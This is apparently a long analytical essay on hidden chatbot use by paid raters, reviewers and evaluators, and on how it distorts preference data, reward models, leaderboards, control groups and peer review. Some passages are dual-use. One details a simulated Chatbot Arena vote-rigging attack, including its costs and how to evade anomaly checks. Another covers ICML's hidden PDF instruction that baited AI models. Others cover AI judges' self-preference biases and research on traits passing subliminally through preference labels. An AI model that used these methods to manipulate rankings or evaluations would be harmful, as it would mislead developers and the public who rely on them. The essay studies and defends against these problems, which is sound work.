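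The threat of dismissal should deter cheating less when the work is already insecure. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them") describes a writer who had to install monitoring software to work for Mercor. Her project stopped two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. When she was offered another, she worked until she could no longer stay awake. The rater in the earlier example saves $5 per critique by cheating and would lose $2,000 if dismissed, so cheating pays if the chance of getting caught is below one in 400. If he expects the project to last only one more week, at the union survey's median of 29 hours and $15 an hour, he would lose $435, and cheating pays if the chance is below one in 87.

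The risk of having work rejected for using AI is far lower on Prolific. Researchers there approved 99.6% of the submissions in which Sehgal and colleagues found ChatGPT use, compared with 99.7% of the others. In 60 of the ChatGPT cases, the study's instructions had explicitly banned AI, but all 60 workers got paid.

### Clicks and rankings

A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on its choice leaves only the click and the time it took, whereas a chatbot-written critique leaves text to examine. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* predicted that workers would soon use AI for multiple-choice questions too, and Sehgal and colleagues' data support that prediction. About 53% of the AI-assisted submissions included help with a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended answers.

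The browser can record when a rater copies the question or leaves the page. But Xu and Malkin found that frequent tab-switching was a poor indicator of AI use, with many false alarms and misses (F1 score of 0.545). A rater who photographs the screen with a phone triggers neither signal.

A rater's choice and the written explanation for it may come from different sources. The survey by Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question about a paragraph. Every chatbot they tried answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of the other participants. The suspected AI users had probably used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without paying attention. A rater could likewise choose at random in a comparison and have a chatbot justify the choice.

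Deliberately bad labels are just as hard to spot one at a time, because honest raters also disagree and make mistakes. Over many comparisons, though, a rater who clicks at random or picks the worst answer will disagree with other raters unusually often. But a rater who follows a competent chatbot may look like one of the best. In the Prolific studies that logged keystrokes, participants whose answers seemed to come from AI or another outside source outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

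## What AI-written labels do to preference data and reward models

When a developer trains a reward model on raters' choices, a choice copied from a chatbot counts as much as one the rater thought about for ten minutes. The damage depends on how many labels are copies and on how much the chatbot's choices differ from people's.

### How the labels mix

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Humans Help LLMs*. It gives each answer a number, its reward r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

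P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

When a reward model gives answers A and B equal rewards, it predicts that raters will choose A 50% of the time. If raters actually choose A 60% of the time, training moves A's reward minus B's towards log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot write more answers like A.

Now suppose that a share ε of the labels, the contamination rate, comes from an AI judge, meaning a language model that someone asks which answer is better. The developer sees a mixture:

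observed preference = (1 − ε) × human preference + ε × AI preference.

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, and an AI judge prefers A 30% of the time. If the AI wrote 30% of the labels, the data will show A preferred 51% of the time. The two answers tie when the AI's share reaches one third, and above that the reward model learns that B is better. Other kinds of bad labels do less harm to this pair.

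| Source of the other labels | How often it picks A | Observed at ε = 0.3 | Observed at ε = 0.4 | Reward difference at ε = 0.4 | Ranking flips above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge that disagrees with people | 30% | 51% | 48% | −0.08 | ε = 1/3 |
| Saboteurs who reverse their own preference | 40% | 54% | 52% | +0.08 | ε = 1/2 |
| Random clicking | 50% | 57% | 56% | +0.24 | Never |
| AI judge that agrees with people, but more strongly | 80% | 66% | 68% | +0.75 | Never |

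Liu and colleagues assume that careless raters flip a coin for every comparison they don't read, as in the third row. Random clicking weakens the signal without reversing it, so a developer can compensate by collecting more data. At ε = 0.4, A's lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 6, and the developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to detect it. With the first row's mixture, more data would only make the developer more confident that B is better.

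In general, if people prefer A with probability h and the AI judge with a lower probability a, the ranking flips when ε exceeds

(h − ½) / (h − a).

AI-written labels reverse the closest preferences first. With the same AI judge, a pair that people split 52% to 48% flips when 9% of the labels are AI-written, while a pair they split 90% to 10% doesn't flip until two thirds are. The true share for paid feedback could be anywhere from about 1% to a third. At 1%, the measured preference in the 60% pair would drop only to 59.7%, which nobody would notice.

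A reward model also scores answers that no rater has seen, so it spreads the AI judge's biases beyond the contaminated pairs. Suppose people split evenly between two equally good answers of different lengths, but the AI judge picks the longer one 70% of the time. At ε = 0.3, the longer answer wins 56% of comparisons, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.24. That is larger than the 0.20 advantage a shorter answer gets when people prefer it 55% of the time. The chatbot can get this extra reward on any question by writing more.

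### The habits that AI judges would bring

Many AI judges favour length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of them on pairs containing an answer and a padded version of it. On a scale where zero means no preference, three favoured the padded version by between 0.24 and 0.44, while a Claude model slightly disfavoured it, at −0.12. These four could usually tell a complete answer from a truncated one, so they weren't judging by length alone.

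Reward models can also learn to favour longer answers without any secret AI use. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reward models gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text didn't help. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports biases in both directions. A reward model based on DeBERTa picked the correct solution to school maths problems 84% of the time when it was the wordy one and 50% when it was the concise one. Four others did better when the correct solution was concise, one of them by 25 points. A buyer therefore can't assume that contamination would make the chatbot wordier, since the effect depends on which chatbots the raters use.

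AI judges may also favour text from their own model or its relatives. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers. A judge that prefers good answers will often prefer its own family's if that family is strong, so the researchers held the answers fixed and compared the judges. Each family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other three. Most of this effect was associated with predictability. Judges tended to prefer text they found easy to predict, and they found their own family's text easiest. Hiding the models' names doesn't remove the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and showing the names slightly reduced the bias.

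Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much of this self-preference comes from uncertainty. A model that can't solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is correct. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judges often chose that one nearly as readily. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Some of the family preference that Awuni and colleagues found could have the same cause, since models from one family probably find the same questions hard.

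The size of the effect matters more for preference data than its cause, and the effect is modest. The average lift in Awuni and colleagues' test was 6.7 points, so at ε = 0.3 it would move an evenly matched pair by about 2 points. It would mostly cancel out when both answers come from the same chatbot. The effect matters more when a developer compares its own model with a competitor's and the raters secretly consult one of the two.

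The order of the answers had a much larger effect. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55% of cases. But if the developer shuffles the order for each rater and the raters paste the answers in as shown, this bias favours answer A as often as answer B and has the same effect as random clicking.

Contamination can also make people look more alike than they are. Suppose the AI judge always picks A, the answer that 60% of people prefer. At ε = 0.3, the observed preference for A is 72%. The ranking is still right, but the minority appears to shrink from 40% to 28%, and the reward difference more than doubles, from 0.41 to 0.94. Training then pushes the chatbot much harder away from what the minority wants. Written feedback could also become less varied, since a hundred critiques from chatbots may contain the same few complaints. *Nine Judges,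 Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites research showing that chatbots, including those from different companies, write strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions.

### Why a majority vote may not help

Buyers often have several raters judge the same pair and take the majority's choice. This works well when raters make mistakes independently. If five such raters each pick the better answer 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. But if three of the five submit the same chatbot's choice, that choice always wins. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time, so is the majority, which is no better than a single rater.

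The usual quality check, agreement between raters, would make the data worse because it favors raters who copy the same chatbot. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of pairs. Two raters who copy one chatbot always agree, even if the chatbot is right only 60% of the time. A buyer who removes raters for disagreeing with the majority would remove the two honest ones.

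Raters who use different chatbots might seem to restore some independence. The standard way to measure this treats a panel of n judges as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With ρ = 0 the panel keeps its full size, and with ρ = 1 it is worth one judge.

Kohli tested nine models from seven families on questions about how sentences relate to each other, with the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. On the first of three datasets the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Human panels share errors too, but Kohli estimates their effective size at 4.0 to 5.8. (The models' shared errors may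 include some questions that the human majority got wrong.)

Better models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Raters who secretly use a variety of leading chatbots would therefore behave much like raters who all use the same one.

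### Raters who see an AI answer first

Many raters may ask a chatbot for its opinion before choosing a label, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (July 2025) suggests that they will usually adopt that opinion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara hired 410 crowd workers to tag excerpts from community conversations, mostly New Yorkers talking about Covid and vaccines. Five workers tagged each excerpt. Some worked unaided, and others saw tags that GPT-4 had suggested.

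A majority of the five unaided workers chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested. Among workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on the format. The effect persisted even though one of the three formats clearly labeled the tags as AI-generated. All five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's tags when unaided and 38% when the page had already highlighted them.

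Workers who saw suggestions gave considered answers, but those answers had moved towards the model's. They took longer on each excerpt (partly because they also had to rate the suggestions), did no worse on test questions and felt more confident. Unaided workers applied one tag, for people who based their vaccine decision on data, to 4 of the 200 excerpts, while workers who saw GPT-4's tags as text applied it to 19. A city health department reading the second set of labels would get a different idea of what persuades its residents.

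The suggestions may have been better than the workers' own first thoughts, but the tags were a matter of interpretation, and the study had no independent correct answers to check them against. GPT-4 and a Llama model agreed more with each other than either did with unaided people, which looks more like a shared way of interpreting the tags than evidence that both models were right. Schroeder and colleagues point out that showing several people the same suggestions inherently raises the agreement between them, so a researcher can't treat agreement as a sign of quality without first knowing that the model is right. Using the same labels to test GPT-4's accuracy would also inflate its score.

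A rater who sees a chatbot's answer before choosing therefore belongs somewhere between the human and AI terms of the contamination formula. His label is partly copied from the chatbot, though he may think of it as his own. Experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers, but the experiment didn't include any experts.

### Training on a model's output

Developers also train chatbots to imitate example answers, which raters can use a chatbot to write. Rare material may then disappear. Suppose one human answer in a hundred mentions an unusual but useful point. A sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of not including it. A model trained only on a sample without the point probably won't make it, and neither will a model trained on the first model's answers. Over several generations, common answers replace the rare ones, which is known as model collapse. This happens only if each generation's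 output replaces the human text. If every new dataset also includes fresh human answers, the rare point keeps reappearing. If only a few percent of the answers were AI-written, most of the human answers would remain, but a developer that mistakes AI text for fresh human text can't tell how well its data protects against collapse.

A model's traits might also spread through data unrelated to them. In earlier experiments, models trained on another model's lists of numbers took on that model's preferences, such as a favourite animal. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choices between answers could also pass on traits. A small model, the student, wrote several continuations of a list of numbers. A copy of the same model, instructed to love cats, acted as the judge. For each list, the preferred continuation was the one whose probability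 rose most when the judge had those instructions. The researchers then trained the student on these preferences, and a second student on the same pairs with the labels reversed.

The first student gave cats a higher probability than the second did on 82% of test questions. The figure was 96% when the judge favoured lions and 52%, about chance, when it favoured pandas. But these judges used internal probabilities that a rater never sees. When a judge with the same kind of instructions read two continuations and named the one it preferred, the figures fell to 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the preference either failed to spread or moved in the wrong direction. With judges that had acquired the preference through training, a second round of training strengthened the effect when the student imitated the preferred lists, but weakened it when the student learned directly from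 the preferences.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found similar limits when a judge scored the student's output during reinforcement learning. They established that the judge's favourite animal spread to the student in 17 of 48 settings when the judge was built on the student's own base model, and in none when it came from another model family. The changes were small, and the animals the student named changed in only two settings. Kim and Choi then told judges to prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The student's preferences shifted in seven of twelve settings, not always in the judge's direction, and its answers changed in four.

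All of these students were small models, and the researchers gave the judges their traits on purpose. If a rater working for OpenAI secretly uses ChatGPT, the judge and the student might meet the condition of having related base models. But the rater submits only a choice, and choices that a judge made by reading the answers had the least reliable effect. For now, there is better evidence for worrying about an AI judge's ordinary habits than about hidden traits.

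### The case for AI feedback

Developers openly use AI judges on a large scale, and for good reason. Coyne notes that in early comparisons, training on AI feedback worked about as well as training on human feedback, or better, and cost far less. In one method, constitutional AI, people write the principles and a model judges which answers follow them.

Contamination can also help the developer. If 60% of raters pick the factually correct answer and an AI judge picks it 90% of the time, the contamination formula shows that a contamination rate of 0.3 raises the observed preference for the correct answer to 69%. Tired or badly trained raters make many mistakes, and the Prolific workers who seemed to have outside help did better than the rest. On questions of fact, a buyer who removed every AI label might get a worse reward model.

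The best evidence for AI labels comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, July 2025). The team collected 40 million preference pairs and trained its reward models on 26 million. In the first stage, people carefully labelled a relatively small set of pairs. AI judges then labelled others, and the prompt for each new pair included similar pairs with their human labels. In the second stage, AI judges and reward models checked millions more without human help. The best 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 88.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

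Some of that success may reflect agreement with other AI models. Kohli notes that one of the seven benchmarks, RewardBench 2, takes some of its correct answers from AI models. But the new model also leads on a benchmark of human preferences, scoring 79.8 to the earlier model's 64.2.

Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of their method mattered, using a single early round.

| How they curated the preference pairs | Change in average score |
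|---|---|
| AI judges alone | +0.1 |
| People and AI judges, first experiment | +2.3 |
| People who saw only the conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| People who also saw AI-written notes on what a good answer needed | +1.1 |
| People with those notes, search engines and AI assistants, under a strict protocol | +3.2 |

AI judges added almost nothing by themselves, although today's judges are much more capable than those of early 2025. People without help added only 0.4 points, so human origin wasn't enough either. The best labels came from people who consulted AI models under strict rules. They had to look up facts and have code run, could not leave the whole judgment to a model, and remained responsible for the final choice. OpenAI's reviewers could not work this way because they may not use AI, even to correct grammar.

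Secret AI labels can still do harm. Liu and colleagues chose their AI judges, shuffled the order of the answers and combined the verdicts of several models. They also kept the human labels separate and used them to find the reward model's mistakes. A buyer who doesn't know which labels came from a chatbot can do none of this. If the supposedly human set is full of AI labels, the AI judges will copy examples labelled by other AI judges, and anyone who checks the reward model against that set will count the judges' shared errors as correct.

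### When a label has to come from a person

Coyne's three roles for raters (extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence and exercising authority) suit different questions, some of which don't need a human answer.

| Question for the rater | The rater's role | Does a person have to make the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extending the designers' judgment | No, if the AI judge matches the designers |
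| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | No, but copies of one model's answer should count once |
| Are these song lyrics offensive? | Evidence about what a community thinks | Yes |
| Should the chatbot take sides in a political dispute? | Authority to decide | Yes |

The questions and roles come from Coyne, and the last column follows from them. The company mainly decides matters of style, since it may give its chatbot whatever tone it likes. It can test whether an AI judge agrees with the designers more than human raters do by labeling a few hundred pairs itself and comparing both sets of labels with its own.

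An AI model can judge a medication dose well, perhaps better than most raters, but it is a mistake to count its judgment several times. Independent approvals from five nurses are strong evidence that a dose is safe, but if each nurse asked the same chatbot, their approvals provide little more evidence than the chatbot's answer alone.

Offensiveness is different because the goal is to measure what people think. If 60% of a community finds some lyrics acceptable and the developer's data shows 51%, the data is wrong, however well the AI judge reasons. Coyne adds that agreement between raters and agreement with the designers' own labels are both unsuitable checks here, since members of a community disagree. These two checks are also the most likely to reward raters who copy a chatbot.

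On political disputes, raters decide as representatives of the public. A rater who takes a chatbot's advice and then makes a choice has arguably still taken part, but a rater who pastes in the question and selects the answer the chatbot picks, without reading either answer, has not.

Developers don't always say which role they have in mind. Coyne quotes the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, who wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences." They screened raters for agreement with their own labels. In an early study, Anthropic's researchers let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Undisclosed AI labels would do more damage to the Anthropic study, because it relied on the workers' independent views.

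Coyne also warns about companies that claim to follow the public's judgment while keeping control themselves, so that they seem to share responsibility for harm when most of that responsibility is still theirs. Undetected AI labels could put an honest company in a similar position, since it would be citing public judgments that the public never made. A developer that wants both public authority and cheap labels can get them openly through Collective Constitutional AI, which Coyne describes. A representative group of people chooses the principles, and an AI model applies them to individual answers.

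## What is lost in evaluations and human review

Developers also rely on human judgment after training, to evaluate a model and to approve its work. If an AI model secretly supplies that judgment, the trained model stays the same, but the people deciding how to use it get wrong information about it.

### Contaminated control groups

To measure how much AI helps people, researchers compare a group that may use it with a control group that may not. Suppose 40% of people can complete a task unaided and 60% can with AI, a true benefit of 20 points. If 30% of the controls secretly use AI and get the full benefit, 46% of the control group will succeed, and the measured benefit will be 14 points. In general, if rule-breakers benefit as much as everyone else,

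measured benefit = true benefit × (share of the AI group using AI − share of the control group using AI).

Contamination has a similar effect when unaided people set the standard for a model. If experts score 90% on a test and the model scores 70%, but 30% of the experts hand in the model's answers, the experts' average drops to 84% and their lead shrinks from 20 points to 14. A model that scores higher than the experts would raise their average instead, and its lead would shrink by the same proportion.

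In safety research, this error can make a dangerous model look harmless. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that someone could misuse, and closely restricted its control group. The 153 participants worked at the laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions, using laptops and phones that the study provided. Firewalls blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the 76 controls, who could read online forums but not post, and had no email or messaging. The two groups worked in separate spaces, and nobody was allowed to study the tasks at home.

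In an exit survey, four controls said they had used AI, in at most a quarter of sessions. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Even if all four had received the full benefit of AI throughout, the study would still have measured a true benefit of 20 points as about 19. Secret AI use therefore probably doesn't explain why the study found no significant difference in its main outcome, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the controls achieved. The small number of successes is a bigger problem, because it left the study with little power to detect a benefit.

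Enforcing a ban can also distort the result by driving people away. From August 2025, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid 57 software developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects. It allowed or banned AI at random for each of more than 800 tasks. Recruitment became harder because many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was banned.

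Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on six tasks and 60% on four others of equal length. The average saving is 30%, but if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving will be 10%. In METR's raw data, AI saved developers from an earlier study 18% of their time and new recruits 4%, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. A ban on AI can therefore make AI look less useful than it is, whether the ban is broken or strictly enforced.

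### Votes on model leaderboards

Some leaderboards, such as Chatbot Arena, rank models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Hiding the names should stop people from voting for a favourite. The site calculates ratings from the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models also use.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that the models' names were easy to recover. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to each prompt and trained a simple classifier on the words in those answers. With the best prompts, it recognised most target models about 95% of the time. They then simulated an attack on the site's historical votes, in which the attacker voted only when the classifier identified the target.

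| Change in the target's rank | Votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The 696 votes that put the second-ranked model first equalled only 3.5% of the votes it already had. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) presents a more efficient attack. It needed only hundreds of votes because the attacker also voted in contests that didn't involve the target model, which still affect the ratings to some extent. Both attacks were simulated, and Chatbot Arena said at the time that it knew of no real attempt.

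Without defences, the first attack would cost about $440, mostly to train the classifier. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for suspicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. If each account could submit only 100 prompts, an attacker would need 450 accounts to move a model from second place to first. Rejecting repeated prompts would force the attacker to train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, or $99,000 in total.

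The researchers also proposed flagging users whose votes differ from the usual pattern. Attackers could evade this by voting in line with the public ranking whenever their target wasn't involved. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking would expose attackers who did this, but would also mislead honest readers.

These defences make it expensive for one attacker to cast many votes, but they don't stop thousands of ordinary users from each asking a chatbot which answer is better. Suppose people split evenly between two models and the chatbot picks one of them 60% of the time. Each vote that follows the chatbot then shifts the balance by a tenth of a vote on average, compared with half a vote for an attacker who always picks that model. About 3,500 such votes could have the same effect as the attacker's 696, without anyone intending to manipulate the ranking. The same could happen in paid evaluations,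 because graders may consult the same chatbots.

### AI-written peer reviews

The best public data on AI in expert review comes from machine-learning conferences, where researchers judge one another's papers. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reported that a test of reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) labelled 21% fully AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half. The test labelled nearly all reviews from the 2022 conference fully human.

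ICLR allowed people to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. It used detectors only to select papers and reviews for examination by area chairs, the researchers who oversee reviewers. The conference promised to act only on concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. This protects honest writers from false flags, but a reviewer who secretly submits a plausible AI review is unlikely to be penalized.

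The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies on reviewers' use of AI in 2026. One banned AI, and the other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. The ban applied only to reviewers who had agreed to it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers tried to detect AI use. They hid an instruction in the PDF of each paper, telling any AI model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000.

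The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked every case, in part because an honest reviewer might have noticed the instruction and mentioned it. The organisers estimated a one in 10,000 chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the ban. They rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers, who had been required to review in order to submit their own work. The rejections also penalised any co-authors who had followed the rules. The organisers said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

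The trap missed most AI use. It worked only if a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot, the chatbot obeyed the instruction, and the reviewer left both phrases in the review. People also knew about the trap for almost the whole review period. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a sample of the conference's reviews through Pangram, which classified 52% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. If the other 48% all contained AI text, the trap caught about 3% of them.

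In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of 732 reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, a lower share than Pangram estimated. Pangram's figure may be too high as a measure of rule-breaking, because the ban allowed inadvertent AI use in grammar checkers. The survey may have undercounted AI use, because it excluded reviewers whom the trap had caught and because reviewers who had won awards for their work were more likely to respond.

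In June 2026 the organisers of a track at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used the detector Pangram to police authors' use of AI. The track was for position papers, which argue for a view, and it allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. Pangram flagged every passage in 28% of the 969 submissions. The organisers worried that a few AI sentences could cause it to flag a long passage, so they repeated the test with passages of about 100 words. With the shorter passages, the share of papers with at least 90% of their passages flagged fell from 43% to 13%.

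They rejected 178 papers, normally without appeal:

- 77 had scores of at least 90%.
- 79 had scores of at least 80%, and an author who had another rejected paper or had submitted several papers alone.
- 22 had scores of at least 50%, and authors who had denied using AI or had not declared any use.

Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors could appeal. They had to supply a version history showing that they had developed the argument before AI edited it and had checked the text afterwards.

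The evidence behind these thresholds is mixed. The organisers had GPT-5.5 edit ten human passages in permitted ways, and Pangram didn't classify any of the results as AI-generated. But ten clean results rule out only an error rate above about 26%. Pangram also flagged less than half of the text in each of 159 control papers from 2022. That is stronger evidence, but those papers had no AI copy-editing, which the rules allowed. An honest author with a score of 90% and a full set of drafts would normally have had no chance to show those drafts. The organisers accepted that some cases would be borderline and argued that authors who use AI heavily should be responsible for documenting their work.

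### Did the AI reviews change anything?

Kim and colleagues also ran a randomised trial at ICML. They assigned reviewers who were willing to follow either policy to the ban or the permissive policy, then compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average scores differed by only 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

Some reviewers in the control group also used AI, so the trial's result does not show that AI makes no difference to reviewers' scores. Dividing that result by the difference in AI use between the two groups gives a rough estimate of AI's effect.

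| Measure of AI use | Under the ban | Permissive policy | Difference | Effects on scores the trial can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 22.5% | 91.5% | 69 points | −0.10 to +0.10 |
| Reviews Pangram did not classify as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | −0.52 to +0.55 |

AI had almost no effect on average scores if the survey is right, but the effect could be as large as half a point if Pangram's figures are the better measure. The survey covers more than the randomised reviewers and counts any use, including help with understanding a paper, while Pangram detects only AI text. Kim and colleagues point out that the policies did change how much reviewers used AI, so disobedience alone can't explain the tiny effect. Disobedience could still hide a moderate effect, though.

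The quality ratings are also inconclusive. Area chairs gave slightly higher ratings to reviews of papers under the permissive policy. Those reviews were about 7% longer, and adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators preferred reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information.

Scores and ratings can also stay the same while reviewers do less of the judging. Under the permissive policy, 14.8% of surveyed reviewers used AI to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, which the policy prohibited. One reviewer said AI had sometimes influenced them to change their final judgment.

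### Approving AI work

Companies often require a person to approve an AI model's work. This protects against the model's mistakes only if the person notices some that the model misses. When the person secretly asks the same model whether its work is correct, the model is checking its own work.

Using a different model helps less than one might expect. Suppose two models each make mistakes at rate e and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The share of the first model's mistakes that the second also makes is

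e + ρ(1 − e).

For the three frontier models that Hossain and colleagues compared, which had error rates of about 8% and a correlation of 0.56, the formula gives 60%. If a model with an 8% error rate makes 1,000 decisions, 80 will be wrong. An equally accurate checker who makes independent mistakes would miss about 6 of them, a model from another company would miss about 48, and the same model giving the same answers would miss all 80. In each case the company's records would show that a person had approved the work. In the last case they would also show no errors, so anyone who used the approvals to measure the model's accuracy would conclude that it was perfect.

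A second look by the same model may still find mistakes if the model runs the code, looks up a source or starts again with different instructions. The correlation of 0.56 comes from choices between pairs of answers, and it may be higher or lower for other tasks.

Peer review is one place to look for such effects in practice, because AI now helps to write both papers and reviews. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined more than 125,000 paper-review pairs to see whether AI-assisted reviews treat AI-assisted papers differently. A systematic effect appeared at first, but this doesn't prove that AI models favour AI writing, because the same pattern could arise if AI-assisted papers differ in quality and AI-assisted reviews are more lenient or harsher in general.

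Organisations often respond to these problems by making a named person accountable. ICML held reviewers responsible for the full content of their reviews under both policies. Accountability gives reviewers a reason to be careful, but a name on a review doesn't show that the reviewer read the paper. Of the surveyed reviewers who used AI, 84% said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully, and 83% stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. These figures are self-reported, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found no correlation between reviewers' confidence and the quality of their reviews.

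Coyne's distinction between authority and evidence applies to approvals too. A manager who signs an AI-written safety review without reading it may have validly authorised a product's release, but her signature adds no evidence that the product is safe.

Proof that a person wrote a review wouldn't show that they paid attention. Kim and colleagues describe a conference experiment in which researchers inserted a flaw into a paper, and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. GPT-4, now an old model, could find certain flaws.

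### Open help and hidden substitution

AI can now be very good at reviewing. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. They also summarise other comparisons, which had mixed results. Two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria. But for 119 articles in BMJ Open, the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did.

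AI can also help people write better reviews. In a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews for ICLR 2025, 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which found them more informative.

Readers of a review need to know whether a person or an AI wrote it, even if AI reviews are better than human ones. AAAI-26, another AI conference, added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. An area chair with three human reviews and one labelled AI review can compare them and look into any disagreement. If two of the three reviewers have secretly pasted in a chatbot's opinion, the area chair has one human opinion but thinks there are three. The area chair may then reject a correct human objection because the other reviews seem to outvote it.

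When AI use is open, researchers can also study what it contributes. In its 2026 reviewing experiment, NeurIPS randomly assigns consenting reviewers to work on each paper without help, with a chatbot built into the reviewing site, or with the same chatbot and more guidance on using it. The site logs the reviewers' questions and the chatbot's answers, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which method produced them. But the site can log only its own chatbot, so a reviewer in the unassisted group could use another one undetected and contaminate the comparison.

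## Protecting human data without proof of authorship

A buyer can't prove who chose a label, but she can test whether her labels contain information that a chatbot would not have given her. Any such information probably came from people.

### Agreement beyond the chatbot's answer

Peer prediction, which dates from 2005, scores raters by how their answers relate to one another, without using correct answers. Simple versions reward agreement, so they also reward raters who copy the same chatbot. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, changed the method so that agreement counts only when the chatbot's answers don't explain it. The buyer follows these steps:

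1. She collects labels, with at least two raters for each item.
2. She has a chatbot label all or some of the same items.
3. She sorts the items into groups by the chatbot's label.
4. For each item a rater labelled, she picks another rater at random who also labelled it. The first rater gains a point if their labels agree.
5. She compares the first rater's label with the second rater's label on a random item from the same group. The first rater loses a point if these agree.
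6. She averages the points over all items.

With two possible labels, the expected score is

S = Σₖ P(k) × [P(agree on the same item | k) − P(agree on different items | k)],

where k is the chatbot's label and P(k) is the share of items that received it. With more than two options, a pair of labels counts as agreement if it occurs together more often than chance would predict.

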